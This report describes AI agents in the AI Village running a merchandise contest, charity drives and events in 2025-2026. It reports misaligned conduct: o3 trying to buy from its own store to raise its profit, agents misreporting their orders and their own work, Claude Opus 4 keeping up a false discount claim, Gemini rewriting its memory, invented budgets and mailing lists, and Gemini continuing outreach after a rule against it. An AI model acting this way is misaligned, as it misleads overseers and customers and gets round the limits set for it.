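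Claude 3.7 Sonnet sold T-shirts with Japanese themes for $14.99 and emailed influencers to try to interest them. The emails bounced because it had sent them to an address at "influencer.jp", which was not a real domain. It had also made up an address for thanking donors in the spring, but this time it discovered the mistake itself. The other agents may not have known about the bounced emails, because Gemini 2.5 Pro's account of the contest still credits Claude with "securing marketing collaborations".

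Claude 3.7 Sonnet also believed for a while that it was running a Google Ads campaign, but the campaign had never launched and could hardly have done so with no advertising money. The agent was doing much less marketing than it thought. It still came second, and it made more profit per order than Claude Opus 4 despite its low prices.

o3 put its effort into websites where many people might see a post, but it could not get past their defences. Reddit's automatic moderator removed everything it submitted, as the site had suspended o1's account in April. The technology forum Hacker News locked it out with warnings about CAPTCHA abuse. It ended the contest with two products and three Telegraph articles, and at least one of the articles was about a competitor.

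### The "mystery discount" and o3's own order

The competitor was Claude Opus 4, and the article was about the discount that could supposedly end at any second. Claude Opus 4 had noticed odd-looking prices and concluded that customers were getting 38.5% off through some mechanism it could not identify. It wrote several articles about the "mystery discount" without putting an item in a basket to check the price.

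o3 did make that check. It went through the checkout in Claude Opus 4's store, found no discount and published a correction on Telegraph titled "No, Opus Doesn't Have a 38.5% Discount." This was on 14 July, the day before the deadline. (AI Digest's timeline gives Day 109, but that was a Saturday after the contest had ended. Gemini 2.5 Pro's article links the episode to the chat of 14 July.)

Claude Opus 4 did not withdraw the claim. It presented the exposé as part of the mystery, turning the correction into more publicity. The original claim may have been an honest misreading of the prices, but after o3's test Claude Opus 4 no longer had that excuse. It had specific evidence against the discount and could have repeated the test in a few minutes.

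The false claim probably cost buyers little, since anyone who reached the checkout would have seen the full price before paying. But it could have drawn people to the shop and rushed them into a decision. Claude Opus 4 also had no basis for warning that the offer might end at any second, even if the discount had been real, because it did not know what was supposed to be causing it.

o3 had an obvious interest in embarrassing the leader, but the correction was accurate, and any reader could verify it in the same way. Competition may have encouraged the check. Agents working together on one store would have had less reason to test its advertising. Even so, this is a single case, and the correction came late.

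o3 was not entirely honest in the contest either. On the last day, believing it had sold nothing, it tried to place an order in its own store before the deadline. The announced goal did not forbid this. The order would have added to the store's recorded profit without reflecting any customer demand, and whoever paid for it would have spent more than the store earned, because Printful would have kept the cost of making the item.

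o3 failed to inflate its own result only because it had no payment details. It also didn't need the order, since it already had eight without knowing it.

The attempted purchase had a loose precedent in the previous goal, when the agents voted on who should be their operations lead. According to Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, o3 seemed to break a tie in its own favour by citing a policy that did not exist. Labenz could not tell whether o3 had made the policy up deliberately or hallucinated it. The attempted purchase is less ambiguous because o3 knew that it was buying from itself, though it is unclear whether it saw anything wrong with that.

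### Help between rivals

The agents kept sharing technical fixes throughout the contest, even after the organisers reminded them that they were competing. A purely competitive seller would have kept quiet about how to get a store online, especially if all four were selling to the same few viewers. o3's article, which attacked a false claim, is the only clear case of one agent acting against another. There is no sign that anyone tampered with a rival's store or gave deliberately bad advice.

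Habit and training may explain some of this. Both of the Village's earlier main goals had been collaborative, and the agents' developers train them to be helpful. AI Digest counted 40 requests from other agents to Claude Opus 4 during its whole stay in the Village. Opus 4 agreed to 97% of them and carried out 83%. It made only four requests of its own. These figures also cover several collaborative goals, so they don't isolate how it treated its rivals.

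Helping also required little sacrifice. A message in the group chat took seconds, and an agent did not lose a customer by explaining a Printful form. The contest never forced the agents to choose between helping a rival and winning, so it did not show how generous they would be under stronger pressure.

Nobody has measured how much the shared fixes achieved. The fixes depended on correct diagnoses, and the agents often diagnosed faults that did not exist. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed stuck for days despite the others' advice, blaming its browser, its terminal and Printful in turn. On 10 July, Zak and Larissa from the organisers' team stepped in. Zak found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was misusing the coordinate function and had been clicking in the wrong places.

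## What the agents believed they had sold and what the accounts showed

On 16 July 2025, the day after the contest ended, Binksmith went through the agents' Printful accounts and posted the results in a chat message, which AI Digest reproduces. The four stores had taken $979 from 44 orders and made a profit of $255. Three of the four agents were wrong about how many orders they had received. Claude Opus 4 thought it had about 40, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro thought they had none.

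| Agent | Profit | Revenue | Orders | Profit as share of revenue | Profit per order | Orders the agent believed it had |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | $126 | $564 | 24 | 22% | $5.25 | about 40 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $68 | $198 | 8 | 34% | $8.50 | 8 |
| o3 | $39 | $111 | 8 | 35% | $4.88 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $22 | $106 | 4 | 21% | $5.50 | 0 |
| All four | $255 | $979 | 44 | 26% | $5.80 | about 48 |

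Almost three quarters of the customers' money covered Printful's costs. Claude Opus 4 received more than half of the orders but made slightly less than half of the profit. If it had earned as much per order as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it would have made $204. Its discounts may explain part of the difference, but the mix of products could also explain it. Binksmith gave only totals, so the two effects can't be separated. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's orders averaged $24.75 although its T-shirts sold for $14.99, so customers often bought more than one item or the revenue includes shipping.

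The agents made about $2 in profit per agent-hour over the contest's 124 agent-hours, compared with about $7.50 in donations during the charity drive. The 20 days cost around $2,500, nearly ten times the profit, based on running costs an organiser had estimated in the spring.

The order counts also suggest that publicity mattered less than the agents thought. Claude Opus 4 averaged one and a half orders a day from its first sale to the deadline. o3 averaged about one a day, even though it opened its store about a week before the deadline and Reddit removed all its posts. Many of the buyers probably already knew about the stores. Tekofsky writes in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that the Village's viewers often bought from the agents. But there were so few orders that a handful of people could have produced these rates.

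### Three wrong counts

Binksmith thought that Claude Opus 4 had misread Printful's interface and that o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had not looked at their order pages recently. Claude Opus 4 admitted its mistake in the chat soon afterwards. According to AI Digest, Claude Opus 4 had seen "(4) Orders" in the title of a browser tab and mistaken this count of active orders for its total number of orders.

That misreading would make the count too low, so it does not explain how Claude Opus 4 reached 40. The agent may have counted the same orders repeatedly by adding the number to a running total each time it looked, but nobody has published a reconstruction.

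o3 had some reason to expect an empty order page, since its attempts at publicity had failed, but a look at the page would have spared it the attempt to buy from its own store.

Three of the four agents reported the wrong number of orders, but their errors nearly cancelled out. The four counts added up to 48, only 9% more than the true total, and correctly put Claude Opus 4 first, so neither the total nor the leader would have revealed the errors.

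In the charity drive, anyone could see the donation total on JustGiving and correct an agent that got it wrong, but a Printful order page is visible only to people who can log in to the account. The agents ran separate, competing stores, and viewers could not post in the chat for the last two weeks, so only the organisers and the agent itself could have noticed a wrong count. The agent could have checked its count in a few clicks.

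Some of the false beliefs ended up in the Village's published history. AI Digest's model-written summary of the contest credits Claude Opus 4 with 40 orders and o3 with none. It also states that Gemini 2.5 Pro never listed a product, although that agent's store received four orders. According to the documentation of AI Digest's *AI Village dataset*, the models that wrote such summaries could not see what happened inside the agents' computer sessions. They would have had to rely heavily on what the agents said in the chat, which probably explains the errors. The documentation also advises researchers to treat an agent's narration "as a claim, not ground truth" and to check the screenshots.

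Tekofsky's human-written review of the year puts the agents' merchandise sales at $200, which matches neither their revenue nor their profit. It also gives the profit of Claude Opus 4's competitors as about $40, which is close to their average of $43, but the runner-up made $68.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro's story of its store

The organisers already had reason to distrust the agents' accounts of their own work. After a public event in June, they asked the four agents to describe how they had organised it. Claude Opus 4 gave an accurate account, but the other three made much of theirs up. The organisers explain in their introduction to Gemini 2.5 Pro's article that they then decided to let an agent tell its story and check the facts themselves.

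Gemini 2.5 Pro described two weeks of "catastrophic system failures". Firefox's password manager blocked the sign-up form, and Printful's "Publish" button did nothing. A drawing program called XPaint opened whenever the agent tried to continue. The agent lost access to the folder containing its designs, and then its terminal, browser and Gmail failed.

The organisers replied in editor's notes that most of these faults were the agent's own mistakes. It tended to misclick, fill in fields incorrectly and then blame the system. The password manager had worked properly, but they confirmed that the terminal scaffolding had been faulty at one point. The XPaint episode also looks like a misclick, because clicking the program's icon can open it, while a website normally cannot.

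On 9 July Gemini 2.5 Pro published an article on Telegraph titled "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help". Carrigan quotes it at length in *The coming deluge of desperate messages from trapped LLMs*. The agent wrote that it could not create a product or contact the administrators, and described itself as "completely isolated".

It was much less isolated than it believed. It had emailed the organisers' help desk but ignored their reply. It could still write in the group chat, which agents use through a tool separate from the browser. It had also opened its Printful store a week earlier, although it had not yet managed to list its bear shirt.

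Carrigan warned against reading such a message as an accurate account of a failure or as a sign that the model felt desperate. He was more concerned that the text might end up in training data. Later models could then learn that publishing a plea for help is what a model does when it gets stuck.

When Zak diagnosed the misclicks the next day, Gemini 2.5 Pro's computer also got a full restart. According to the organisers' dates, the shirt went on sale at about the same time, with five days of the contest left, so the help seems to have worked quickly. But because the restart came at the same time as the diagnosis, the agent could still believe that a broken machine had been the problem.

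Gemini 2.5 Pro's article suggests that it did. The agent accurately reported what Zak had found and called the experience humbling, but still described the earlier trouble as system failures. It also wrote that it had listed the shirt on Redbubble with only a day to go. The organisers corrected both details. The shirt was on Printful, and as far as they knew, the agent's late attempt to open a Redbubble store had failed.

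Gemini 2.5 Pro had thought its store was a "ghost town" and was "stunned" to learn of its four sales. It may have thought its shirt was on Redbubble, in which case it had little reason to look for orders on Printful. It proposed giving its $22 profit to a project that makes browsers more stable.

### Shirts in one size

Viewers told the agents about the single-size T-shirts on 16 July, soon after the chat reopened. AI Digest's account mentions no refund or replacement for the buyer who had an XS they couldn't wear.

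An order page would not have revealed this defect, because it doesn't list people who leave without buying. To find it, an agent had to look at the store as a customer would. Two days earlier, o3 had gone through Claude Opus 4's checkout to test the supposed discount, but it did not report a problem with sizes.

The repairs took parts of two daily sessions, about three hours of running time from the first complaint to a working shirt, though the agents spent some of that time playing a role-playing game. After a viewer told Claude Opus 4 that its repaired shirt was on sale only in 5XL, the agent found that the price also varied by size, from $32 for a Small to $36 for a 5XL. A human called Zaki told it to enter 20 in the retail price column, and that worked.

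o3 had a different problem with Printful that week. It wanted to export its sales data and could not find the button, although Zak kept telling it that the button was there. After searching the page's code and Printful's technical documentation, it concluded that this type of store had no analytics at all. It spent part of the next day programming a tool of its own to record where visitors came from. It had just learned that it had eight orders it did not know about, but it still trusted its own failed search over a human who told it where to look.

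The agents' mistakes with sizes and prices were easy to correct once somebody told them exactly what to click. Telling them only that they had probably made an error helped less. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported its pricing mistake as a critical fault a week after Zak had explained its misclicks.

### How a misclick becomes a lasting belief

A misclick usually produces no error message. The page stays as it was or something unexpected opens, so an agent can easily conclude that the website is broken. Binksmith told The Cognitive Revolution that in mid-2025 agents could add a line to their memory after each chat message or computer session. A wrong diagnosis could be saved within minutes, and the agent would read it again before its next attempt.

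Tekofsky thinks this happened to Gemini 2.5 Pro during the contest. It recorded one interface error after another in its memory and came to expect that the next misclick would be a bug too. This expectation may have begun before the contest. AI Digest's timeline says the agent spent three days of the previous week debugging Firefox's source code until it fixed a problem. It then blamed Firefox's password manager on the first day of the contest.

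When agents shortened their notes, they could remove a false belief only if they had found out it was false. The imagined bugs are connected to the wrong sales figures because an agent that believes it has no working product doesn't open the order page, so it never sees the orders that would prove it wrong.

The Village runs only one copy of most models, so it is hard to tell how much of this comes from the agent's memory and how much from the model. Tekofsky points out that a fresh Gemini 2.5 Pro might not have developed the same habit. To find out, the organisers would have to run several copies with empty memories through the same contest.

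By the summer of 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro believed that a "hostile, intelligent adversary" was working against it through its computer. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* describes how the organisers asked the other agents for help, and the agents talked Gemini out of this belief in nine minutes. A week later the correction was still in its memory, but Gemini was no better at its work. It kept misclicking and now called everything a bug.

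Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model with its own memory, behaved similarly. When Binksmith told the agents that Gemini models were especially likely to mistake their own errors for bugs, Gemini 3 Pro asked for a human volunteer to reproduce the bugs, but the volunteer could not. Kozobarich and Horwitz report in *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* that the agent then rewrote the episode in its memory. The new version credited the agent's own testing with disproving the bugs and left out Binksmith.

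The tendency may be common to Google's models, or Gemini 3 Pro may have picked up the idea from the chat the two agents shared. Kozobarich and Horwitz, who describe their essay as informal observation, also saw Claude agents stop trying tasks after the Gemini agents convinced them that their environment was broken.

Claude Opus 4 also reported bugs. In September 2025 it wrote in its memory that Binksmith had told the agents to stop reporting them and had a "very strong prior on operator error". Two days later, according to AI Digest, it opened a session to add more bugs to its list. The same memory file describes a login problem that Zak had to solve by signing the agent in himself. An agent that always blamed itself would sometimes be wrong too, so it needs to test each diagnosis.

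Gemini 2.5 Pro still often skipped that test in November 2026. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a profile written by another model, describes how the agent reported that a website's search and filters were "completely broken" and then conceded that its testing method was flawed.

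## The second charity drive, April 2026

At the start of April 2026, on the Village's first anniversary, the agents began another charity drive with the same instruction as before. They chose Doctors Without Borders (MSF), which provides medical care in wars, epidemics and disasters. Over about three weeks, 17 people gave $510, which was 10% of the agents' $5,000 target and 26% of what a team of much weaker models had raised a year earlier.

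Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model that wrote most of the public updates, at first presented the campaign as the work of 12 agents, but most of them had little to do with it. By this time the organisers usually divided the group chat into two rooms, as Binksmith explains, so that the most capable models could work without distraction from older ones. The four agents in the room for stronger models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) ran the drive, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, joined them towards the end. The agents in the other room spent the time on a role-playing game, according to AI Digest's model-written summary of the period. The team was therefore about the same size as in the first drive.

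### The donation page and the running total

Claude Opus 4.6 opened the donation page, *AI Village Turns 1* (2026), on Every.org under the name Claude Opus 46 Model. The appeal begins by introducing the Village as a community of AI agents, which donors to the first JustGiving page had to work out from a name. The agents announced the total nearly every time it rose, starting with updates that Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote on Dev.to, a site for programmers, as gemini-3-1-pro.

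| Date (2026) | Total | Donors | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April | $65 | 2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| 7 April | $115 | 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| 8 April | $205 | 5 | gemini-3-1-pro |
| 10 April | $235 | 6 | gemini-3-1-pro |
| 14 April | $300 | – | AI Digest |
| Mid-April | $320 | 12 | gemini-3-1-pro |
| Mid-April | $350 | 14 | gemini-3-1-pro |
| About 20 April | $360 | 15 | gemini-3-1-pro |
| End of the drive | $510 | 17 | AI Digest |

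The Every.org page shows $505, which is $5 less than the final total. The agents' tracker added the gifts on Every.org to any made through DonorDrive, MSF's fundraising service. DonorDrive had brought in nothing by 9 April. A later $5 gift there would explain the difference, but no published record confirms one.

The first six donors gave about $39 each and the next nine about $14 each. Donations had almost stopped at $360 when the last two donors gave $150 between them, nearly 30% of the total.

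### The $232 record

The agents wanted to beat the first drive, which they believed had raised $232. They were citing that figure publicly by 8 April, when Gemini published *How 12 AI Agents Collaborated to Raise $205 for Doctors Without Borders* and asked for a sixth donor to help break the record. At that point the agents expected the second drive to end at 2 pm Pacific time on Friday 10 April. That day Gemini appealed for the last $27.

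A $30 donation then brought the total to $235. Gemini announced this twice, in *VICTORY! We Beat the $232 Benchmark for MSF!* and *WE DID IT! $232 Benchmark Crushed*. With an hour and a half left, it set a new target of $250 in *FINAL COUNTDOWN* (2026).

The drive continued after the deadline, and on Tuesday 14 April (Day 378) Binksmith told the agents that the first drive had raised $1,984. They had been celebrating beating its total, but the figure they had used was less than an eighth of the real amount.

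One agent passed the correction on to the others and described the wrong figure as "the $232 we saw on Sonnet's page". It is unclear which page this was. Neither of the two JustGiving pages from 2025 ended at $232, but the figure could have been an early total. The first drive passed $232 within about a week, and the Malaria Consortium page stood close to that sum on 23 April 2025. None of the agents running the second campaign had taken part in the first, so they could have mistaken an old note or saved page from either moment for a final result.

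The agents could have checked the figure for the first drive, since AI Digest's public timeline lists it as $1,984 and they had a tool for searching the Village's history. They read the current total directly from Every.org's and DonorDrive's data feeds, but did not take the same care with the earlier figure they compared it with.

AI Village's *We hit $205 raised!* credits a commenter called traverse with the "triangulation effect", in which people trust a claim more when they come across it independently in several places. The agents took this as a reason to publish the same data on GitHub, Dev.to, Twitter (now X) and sites for AI agents. But these were copies of one another, so matching numbers showed only that the agents were consistent. Gemini repeated the $232 in at least five posts on Dev.to.

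After Binksmith's correction, Gemini rewrote a post that had celebrated reaching $280 to explain the mistake. It also seems to have retitled the first victory post. gemini-3-1-pro's profile doesn't list that post under its old title, but its posts from 10 April include one called "CORRECTION: The Real Benchmark is ~$2,000!", although the agents only learned of the error four days later. Gemini left the second victory post's title unchanged.

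The mistake may have helped the campaign a little. The sixth gift was just large enough to beat the supposed record, so the donor may have been responding to the appeal for $27. To beat the correct record, the agents would have had to ask for almost $1,800.

### The rule against unsolicited outreach

The agents began by asking for donations on the Effective Altruism Forum, as their predecessors had done. Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) wrote there that "EA-aligned analysis" put MSF's work among the highest-impact uses of donations, but named none, whereas o1 had given a cost per life saved in the first drive. Someone replied in the same thread, asking the agents to read the forum's rules and warning that their comments might count as spam and that they had not shown what MSF had to do with effective altruism. Two of Gemini's updates in the thread ended with negative scores.

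Binksmith then issued a directive, which Gemini quoted in *$205 Raised for Doctors Without Borders* (2026). It began "No unsolicited outreach to humans" and also banned posting on websites that had not expressed an interest in hearing from the agents. Gemini cancelled a planned appeal on IndieHackers, a site for people starting small online businesses, and told readers that Hacker News and the Effective Altruism Forum were now off limits. Moderators on the blogging site Hashnode had deleted Gemini's post for breaking community guidelines.

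The organisers had first adopted a rule of this kind after complaints the previous December. For Christmas they had asked the agents to do random acts of kindness, and Claude Opus 4.5 decided to email thanks to famous programmers, including Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go. The agent found his address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, which reveals the author's email. Pike responded with a furious public post objecting to the resources that AI companies consume and to being thanked by their machines.

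The programmer Simon Willison reconstructed the episode from the Village's public records in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (2025). He also noted that Claude agents had earlier sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists over two weeks that autumn. Most of the emails contained false statements, but the agents had also invented most of the addresses, so fewer people received them.

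Willison thought agents would inevitably make mistakes. He objected to the organisers letting them write to strangers without a human reviewing the messages first. Binksmith replied that the organisers had now told the agents not to send unsolicited emails, and should probably have done so in the autumn. He thought the emails had wasted little of anyone's time, but people had reacted more negatively than the team expected.

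The December rule was only an instruction. Willison at first thought it was worse than taking away the agents' email accounts, but later realised that an agent with a web browser could register for another one. AI Digest's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, a profile written by another model, says that Gemini sent pitches to journalists during the 2026 drive until an organiser reminded it of the rule. Gemini also tried to post on Hacker News and on LessWrong, a forum with many readers interested in AI. AI Village reports that Gemini was annoyed to learn that its writing did not look human.

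On 14 April the organisers added the human review that Willison had wanted by giving the agents a tool for requesting approval. A bug lost every request the agents made that day. Tekofsky fixed it the next day and urged the agents to do something more creative than posting links.

The approval test was hard for a fundraiser to pass. Binksmith describes the criterion as whether a message would provide "substantial value to the human recipient", and an appeal for money mainly benefits somebody else. An offer of free software might pass, but a plain request for a donation probably would not. When the total was $320, Gemini wrote in an update that the agents had submitted several requests and were waiting for answers. AI Digest's summary of the drive describes approvals as slow. It is not known how many requests the organisers granted.

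### Fundraising among AI agents

The agents directed most of their promotion at other AIs. They did not need approval to contact AIs outside the Village, and by 2026 they could do so on several websites. Moltbook was a social network for AI agents, 4claw was a message board, and ClawPrint was a small blogging platform. The agents also used The Colony and AICQ. Gemini told its readers that because of the directive, the team would focus on sites that welcomed AI agents or where it already had a presence. According to AI Village, another reason was that the agents had spent the week before the drive talking to outside AIs and continued to do so.

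Claude Opus 4.6 took this furthest. By 27 May, when AI Village published the count, Opus had written 187,270 of the 187,460 comments on ClawPrint, a site with 37 writers and 3,366 posts. That is about 56 comments for every post. Even if Opus spread them over all the hours the Village had run since the start of April, it averaged more than 1,000 an hour. It must have automated the work, since an agent that clicks and types through a browser manages only a few actions a minute.

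No donation is known to have come from these comments. Outside agents generally had no money to give, and a site with 37 writers could not have reached many humans who did. The comments on ClawPrint fit well with AI Digest's profile of Opus 4.6, which was also written by another model. The profile describes Opus 4.6 as very good at turning a vague goal into a fast production line but poor at asking whether the production line serves the goal.

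Claude Opus 4.7, which joined late, wrote 33 posts on ClawPrint about verification and identity. In several of them it retracted its own claims, including one headed "Third retraction in four days. Same failure mode". Kimi K2.6 posted on the agents' message boards for its few days in the campaign and then mostly waited.

A human supporter called Minuteandone suggested a better way to use these sites, which was to ask other AIs to pass the appeal on to their owners, in the words "Tell your human to donate to MSF." Gemini did this in its posts on 10 April. An assistant that works for one person can reach somebody with a bank account, and that person might take more notice of their own assistant than of an advertisement. But the assistant has to decide that its owner would want to hear about a stranger's fundraiser, and many owners presumably would not.

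On sites meant for humans, the agents did worse than their predecessors. GPT-5.4 gained about ten followers on Twitter, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 177 three weeks into the first drive. Gemini considered Dev.to a welcoming place for technical updates and published at least 18 posts there, but most repeated the same appeal with a new total or deadline.

### The website and its human tester

The agents of 2026 were far better at making things than those in the first drive, when o1 spent six days failing to send one email with an attachment. They built a 29-page campaign website with a trivia game about MSF and a memory game about medical supplies. They also produced two YouTube videos, wrote a poem that the site would reveal when donations reached $500, and compiled a guide to companies that match their employees' donations.

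In *We are 5 AI Agents who built a 29-page Charity Website*, Gemini explained how the agents divided the work. GPT-5.4 organised the data and ran the Twitter account. The two Opus models designed the pages and games, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote more than 34 articles for ClawPrint. The other agents' screens kept freezing, so Gemini did the work that required a graphical browser. Gemini also told readers that the agents were taking part in "a simulation called the AI Village", although the website and the donations were real.

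All the pages took the donation total from a single small data file, which outside programs could also read. A faulty text-editing command once removed a digit, and the site showed $60 instead of $360. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 noticed the error and fixed it across all 29 pages. The agents of 2025 had also recorded wrong totals, but they often kept repeating them. In 2026, several agents were watching the same public page and could compare it with Every.org.

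Minuteandone tested much of what the agents made. GPT-5.4 had assumed it could not open a YouTube channel, and opened one only after Minuteandone told it that it could. Minuteandone also noticed that the links in a video's description were cut off, and suggested that the agents build a game. The agents generally responded within minutes.

Minuteandone objected that the website's generator of thank-you letters for donors "feels kinda like your lying", because the letters were not personal and did not come from the agents. The agents then fixed this. A similar but more serious problem had come up in the first drive, when GPT-4o offered donors personalised emails that it probably had no way of sending. Both times, the agents made thanking donors part of the campaign but paid little attention to what donors would receive.

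The agents also offered services in return for gifts. *48-Hour Sprint* promised that during a two-day push to reach $500, an agent would review a résumé or write some code for anyone who gave $20 or more. Thirteen people had already donated, and *Sprint to $500* (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026) put the total at $330. The 14th donor gave $20, which brought the total to the $350 announced in *New YouTube Video* (2026), and the 15th gave $10, so at most one of these two gifts was large enough to earn a service. The total was still $360 when Gemini summed up the team's work about 20 April.

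GPT-5.4 spent much of the remaining time repeatedly searching the chat history to check what everyone else was doing. When the campaign ended, it changed "are raising money" to "raised money" on dozens of pages so that later visitors would not think the appeal was still running.

### Why the second drive raised less

The organisers aimed to give the new team about as many hours as the first team had, and they seem to have succeeded. The drive was still under way on 22 April, and by then the Village had run for about 60 hours since the anniversary.

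| | 2025 drive | 2026 drive |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | $1,984 | $510 |
| Target | $7,000 | $5,000 |
| Donors | 26 | 17 |
| Average gift | $76 | $30 |
| Hours the Village ran | 66 | at least about 60 |
| Raised per running hour | about $30 | at most about $8.50 |
| Group chat | mostly open to viewers | agents only |

The second drive lasted fewer calendar days because the Village now ran longer each day. The shorter schedule explains little of the difference in money raised, since the first drive had already raised $1,704 by its 22nd day.

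AI Village attributes the drop mainly to a smaller audience, which it blames partly on the closed chat. It also says the novelty had worn off because many people were using AI agents at work by then. The organisers have not published viewer numbers for either drive.

The donors' messages support the idea that the money came from people interested in the agents. One wrote "You guys are precious!!", another "Good job guys", and a third sent a poem. Only one of the readable messages also praised MSF. The messages from 2025 were similar, so people seem to have given for much the same reason in both years.

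The drop in the size of gifts reduced the total more than the drop in the number of donors. The average gift fell by 60%, while the number of donors fell by only about a third. At the 2025 average, the second drive's 17 donors would have given about $1,300, whereas 26 donors, as many as in 2025, would have given only $780 at the 2026 average. A smaller audience would most obviously reduce the number of donors, not the size of their gifts.

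The closed chat could explain some of that too. Viewers who had spent days talking to the agents and helping them out of trouble might well have given more than people who came across a web page. In 2025 one viewer offered to match other people's gifts. One or two large gifts could also have raised the first drive's average, but most of the individual amounts needed to check this are missing.

The outreach rule is another possible cause, which AI Village doesn't mention in its explanation. The rule closed off most places where the agents could have found new donors, and they also lost time to the bug and the wait for approvals. Donations averaged about $30 a day in the first week and about $20 a day after that. The drop is weak evidence of the rule's effect, because people who already know about a campaign usually give at the start, and two gifts at the end make up almost half of what came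 in after the first week.

Free access may also not have helped much. The 2025 agents could contact almost anyone, but their outreach had no clear effect on donations. The 2026 agents' early posts on the Effective Altruism Forum received negative scores and a warning about spam. More posts of the same kind would probably have annoyed more people than they persuaded. The rule may have mattered more because it exempted AIs, which made sites full of other agents the easiest places to keep busy. AI Digest's summary credits the team with moving from these sites towards humans after criticism, but by then the team had spent much of the drive on the sites.

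Promotion to AIs was of some use, though, since at least two of the 17 donors had a connection to the agents' contacts with other AIs. One donation came from a man named Evan together with a copy of Claude Opus 4.6 that worked for him. Their message said they had met the Village's agents during the earlier goal of contacting outside AIs. Another came near the end from a GitHub user called AliKelDev, who had previously helped Gemini verify its Moltbook account. Like many of the 2025 donors, who had talked to the agents in the chat, both had dealt with the agents directly before giving.

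## Buying for two public events, 2025 and 2026

The charity drives and the merchandise contest mostly required the agents to bring in money. Two events in San Francisco gave them things to buy: a venue, food and printing. They had no money for the first, on 18 June 2025, and held it in a public park. The second, on 13 June 2026, had a hired hall, printed signs and a cake, but a human named Larissa Schiavo signed the rental agreement and did the shopping.

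### A venue search with an invented budget

The first event came between the 2025 charity drive and the merchandise contest. The organisers let the agents choose their own goal, and the agents decided to write an interactive story and celebrate it with 100 people in person.

o3 took charge of finding a venue. On 15 May it found three rooms on the rental site Peerspace for between $460 and $920, as well as free rooms at San Francisco Public Library. When someone asked how the team would pay, o3 proposed charging "the shared Agent Village credit card", according to AI Digest's timeline. Binksmith replied, "There is no agent village credit card, I think that's a hallucination." The agents then planned to use crowdfunding and ticket sales, but there is no sign that they collected anything. On the day of the event, Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the team's funds and found zero.

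o3 had also made up a budget, as AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet negotiated with one venue by email before finding out that it cost $7,500, which was more than even the imaginary budget allowed. The venue was probably The Melody. It quoted the agents $7,500 to $15,500, according to the day-by-day account in AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*. The bottom of that range was nearly four times what the first charity drive had raised.

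The search was also slow. In 26 days, o3 sent one email to a venue, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sent three, and Claude Opus 4, which joined a week into the search, sent four.

Free venues also had obstacles. The County Fair Building seats 280 people but requires an application 30 days ahead, and other places required a permit or proof of nonprofit status. Oakland's public library had a suitable room but closed at 5:30 pm on Saturdays, and the agents planned to start at 7 pm. They had set that time themselves and could have moved the event to the afternoon.

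When the library didn't answer emails, Claude Opus 4 concluded that somebody would have to call. The agents could not speak or hear. Claude 3.7 Sonnet asked the organisers to make the call, while o3 insisted it could handle the calls itself. A viewer offered to call, then pointed out that the agents could book online. The agents still wanted to call other venues and spent time trying to open accounts with Google Voice, Twilio and similar services.

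On 10 June Binksmith told the agents to stop looking for venues, pick a public park without getting a permit, and concentrate on getting people to come. o3 immediately chose Dolores Park.

AI Digest suspects that the search would have gone much better with a Claude model in charge. A Claude model might well have realised sooner that there was no money to spend. But it would still have faced the application deadlines and nonprofit requirements, so the agents might still have chosen the park, only earlier.

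### The mailing list that never existed

o3 also invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look it up. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", after the title of the story. Any agent that went looking for the list could now find a file with the right name and nothing in it, which made the list look lost rather than imaginary.

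All four agents spent four days, at two hours a day, trying to recover the list. That was a sixth of the 48 hours the Village ran on this goal. o3 reported checksums (digital fingerprints calculated from a file's contents) for files that weren't there. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox, but its version contained only the agents and the organisers' help desk. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's version also included the addresses of three venues.

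Several people told the agents that the list had never existed, and the agents kept searching. On 13 June Binksmith told them "categorically" that they had not lost any sign-ups. He thought one of them had hallucinated the data and the others had recorded it in their memories. (AI Digest's day-by-day account has people disputing the list as early as 3 June, while its recap places the invention after the choice of park a week later. The recap's order fits better with a four-day search that ended around the time of Binksmith's message.)

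AI Digest attributes this to o3 making things up more often than the other agents, who tended to believe it and save its claims as facts. In the charity drive, o1's invented donors had not created any known work for the other agents, but the mailing list occupied the whole team. During the merchandise contest a month later, o3 tested a rival's false claim about a discount, but on this shared project none of the agents tested o3's claims in time.

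Meanwhile, the agents were overlooking real sign-ups. They had made several forms that the public could not open, and o3 kept sharing cut-off links until viewers taught it to paste them. On 16 June, with two days left, the team believed nobody had confirmed, until Claude Opus 4 opened the form's responses and found eight sign-ups. o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro later missed orders for their merchandise in much the same way.

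### The pizzas in Dolores Park

The agents still needed somebody to read the story aloud. Schiavo answered a tweet from Claude 3.7 Sonnet the day before the event and volunteered, mainly out of curiosity. She worked with Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems could be conscious or deserve moral consideration.

Schiavo writes in *PRIMARY HOPE* that people supplied much of the equipment. She brought a laptop and, because phone reception in the park is poor, a satellite internet terminal. A friend of the organisers streamed the event. Less than an hour before the start, the agents sent her the slides, two posters and a QR code that didn't work.

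AI Digest gives the attendance as 23 in its recap and about 25 in its day-by-day account. Schiavo gives both "20-odd" and "25 or so". She knew most of the people who came, though one attendee said they had flown in from Texas.

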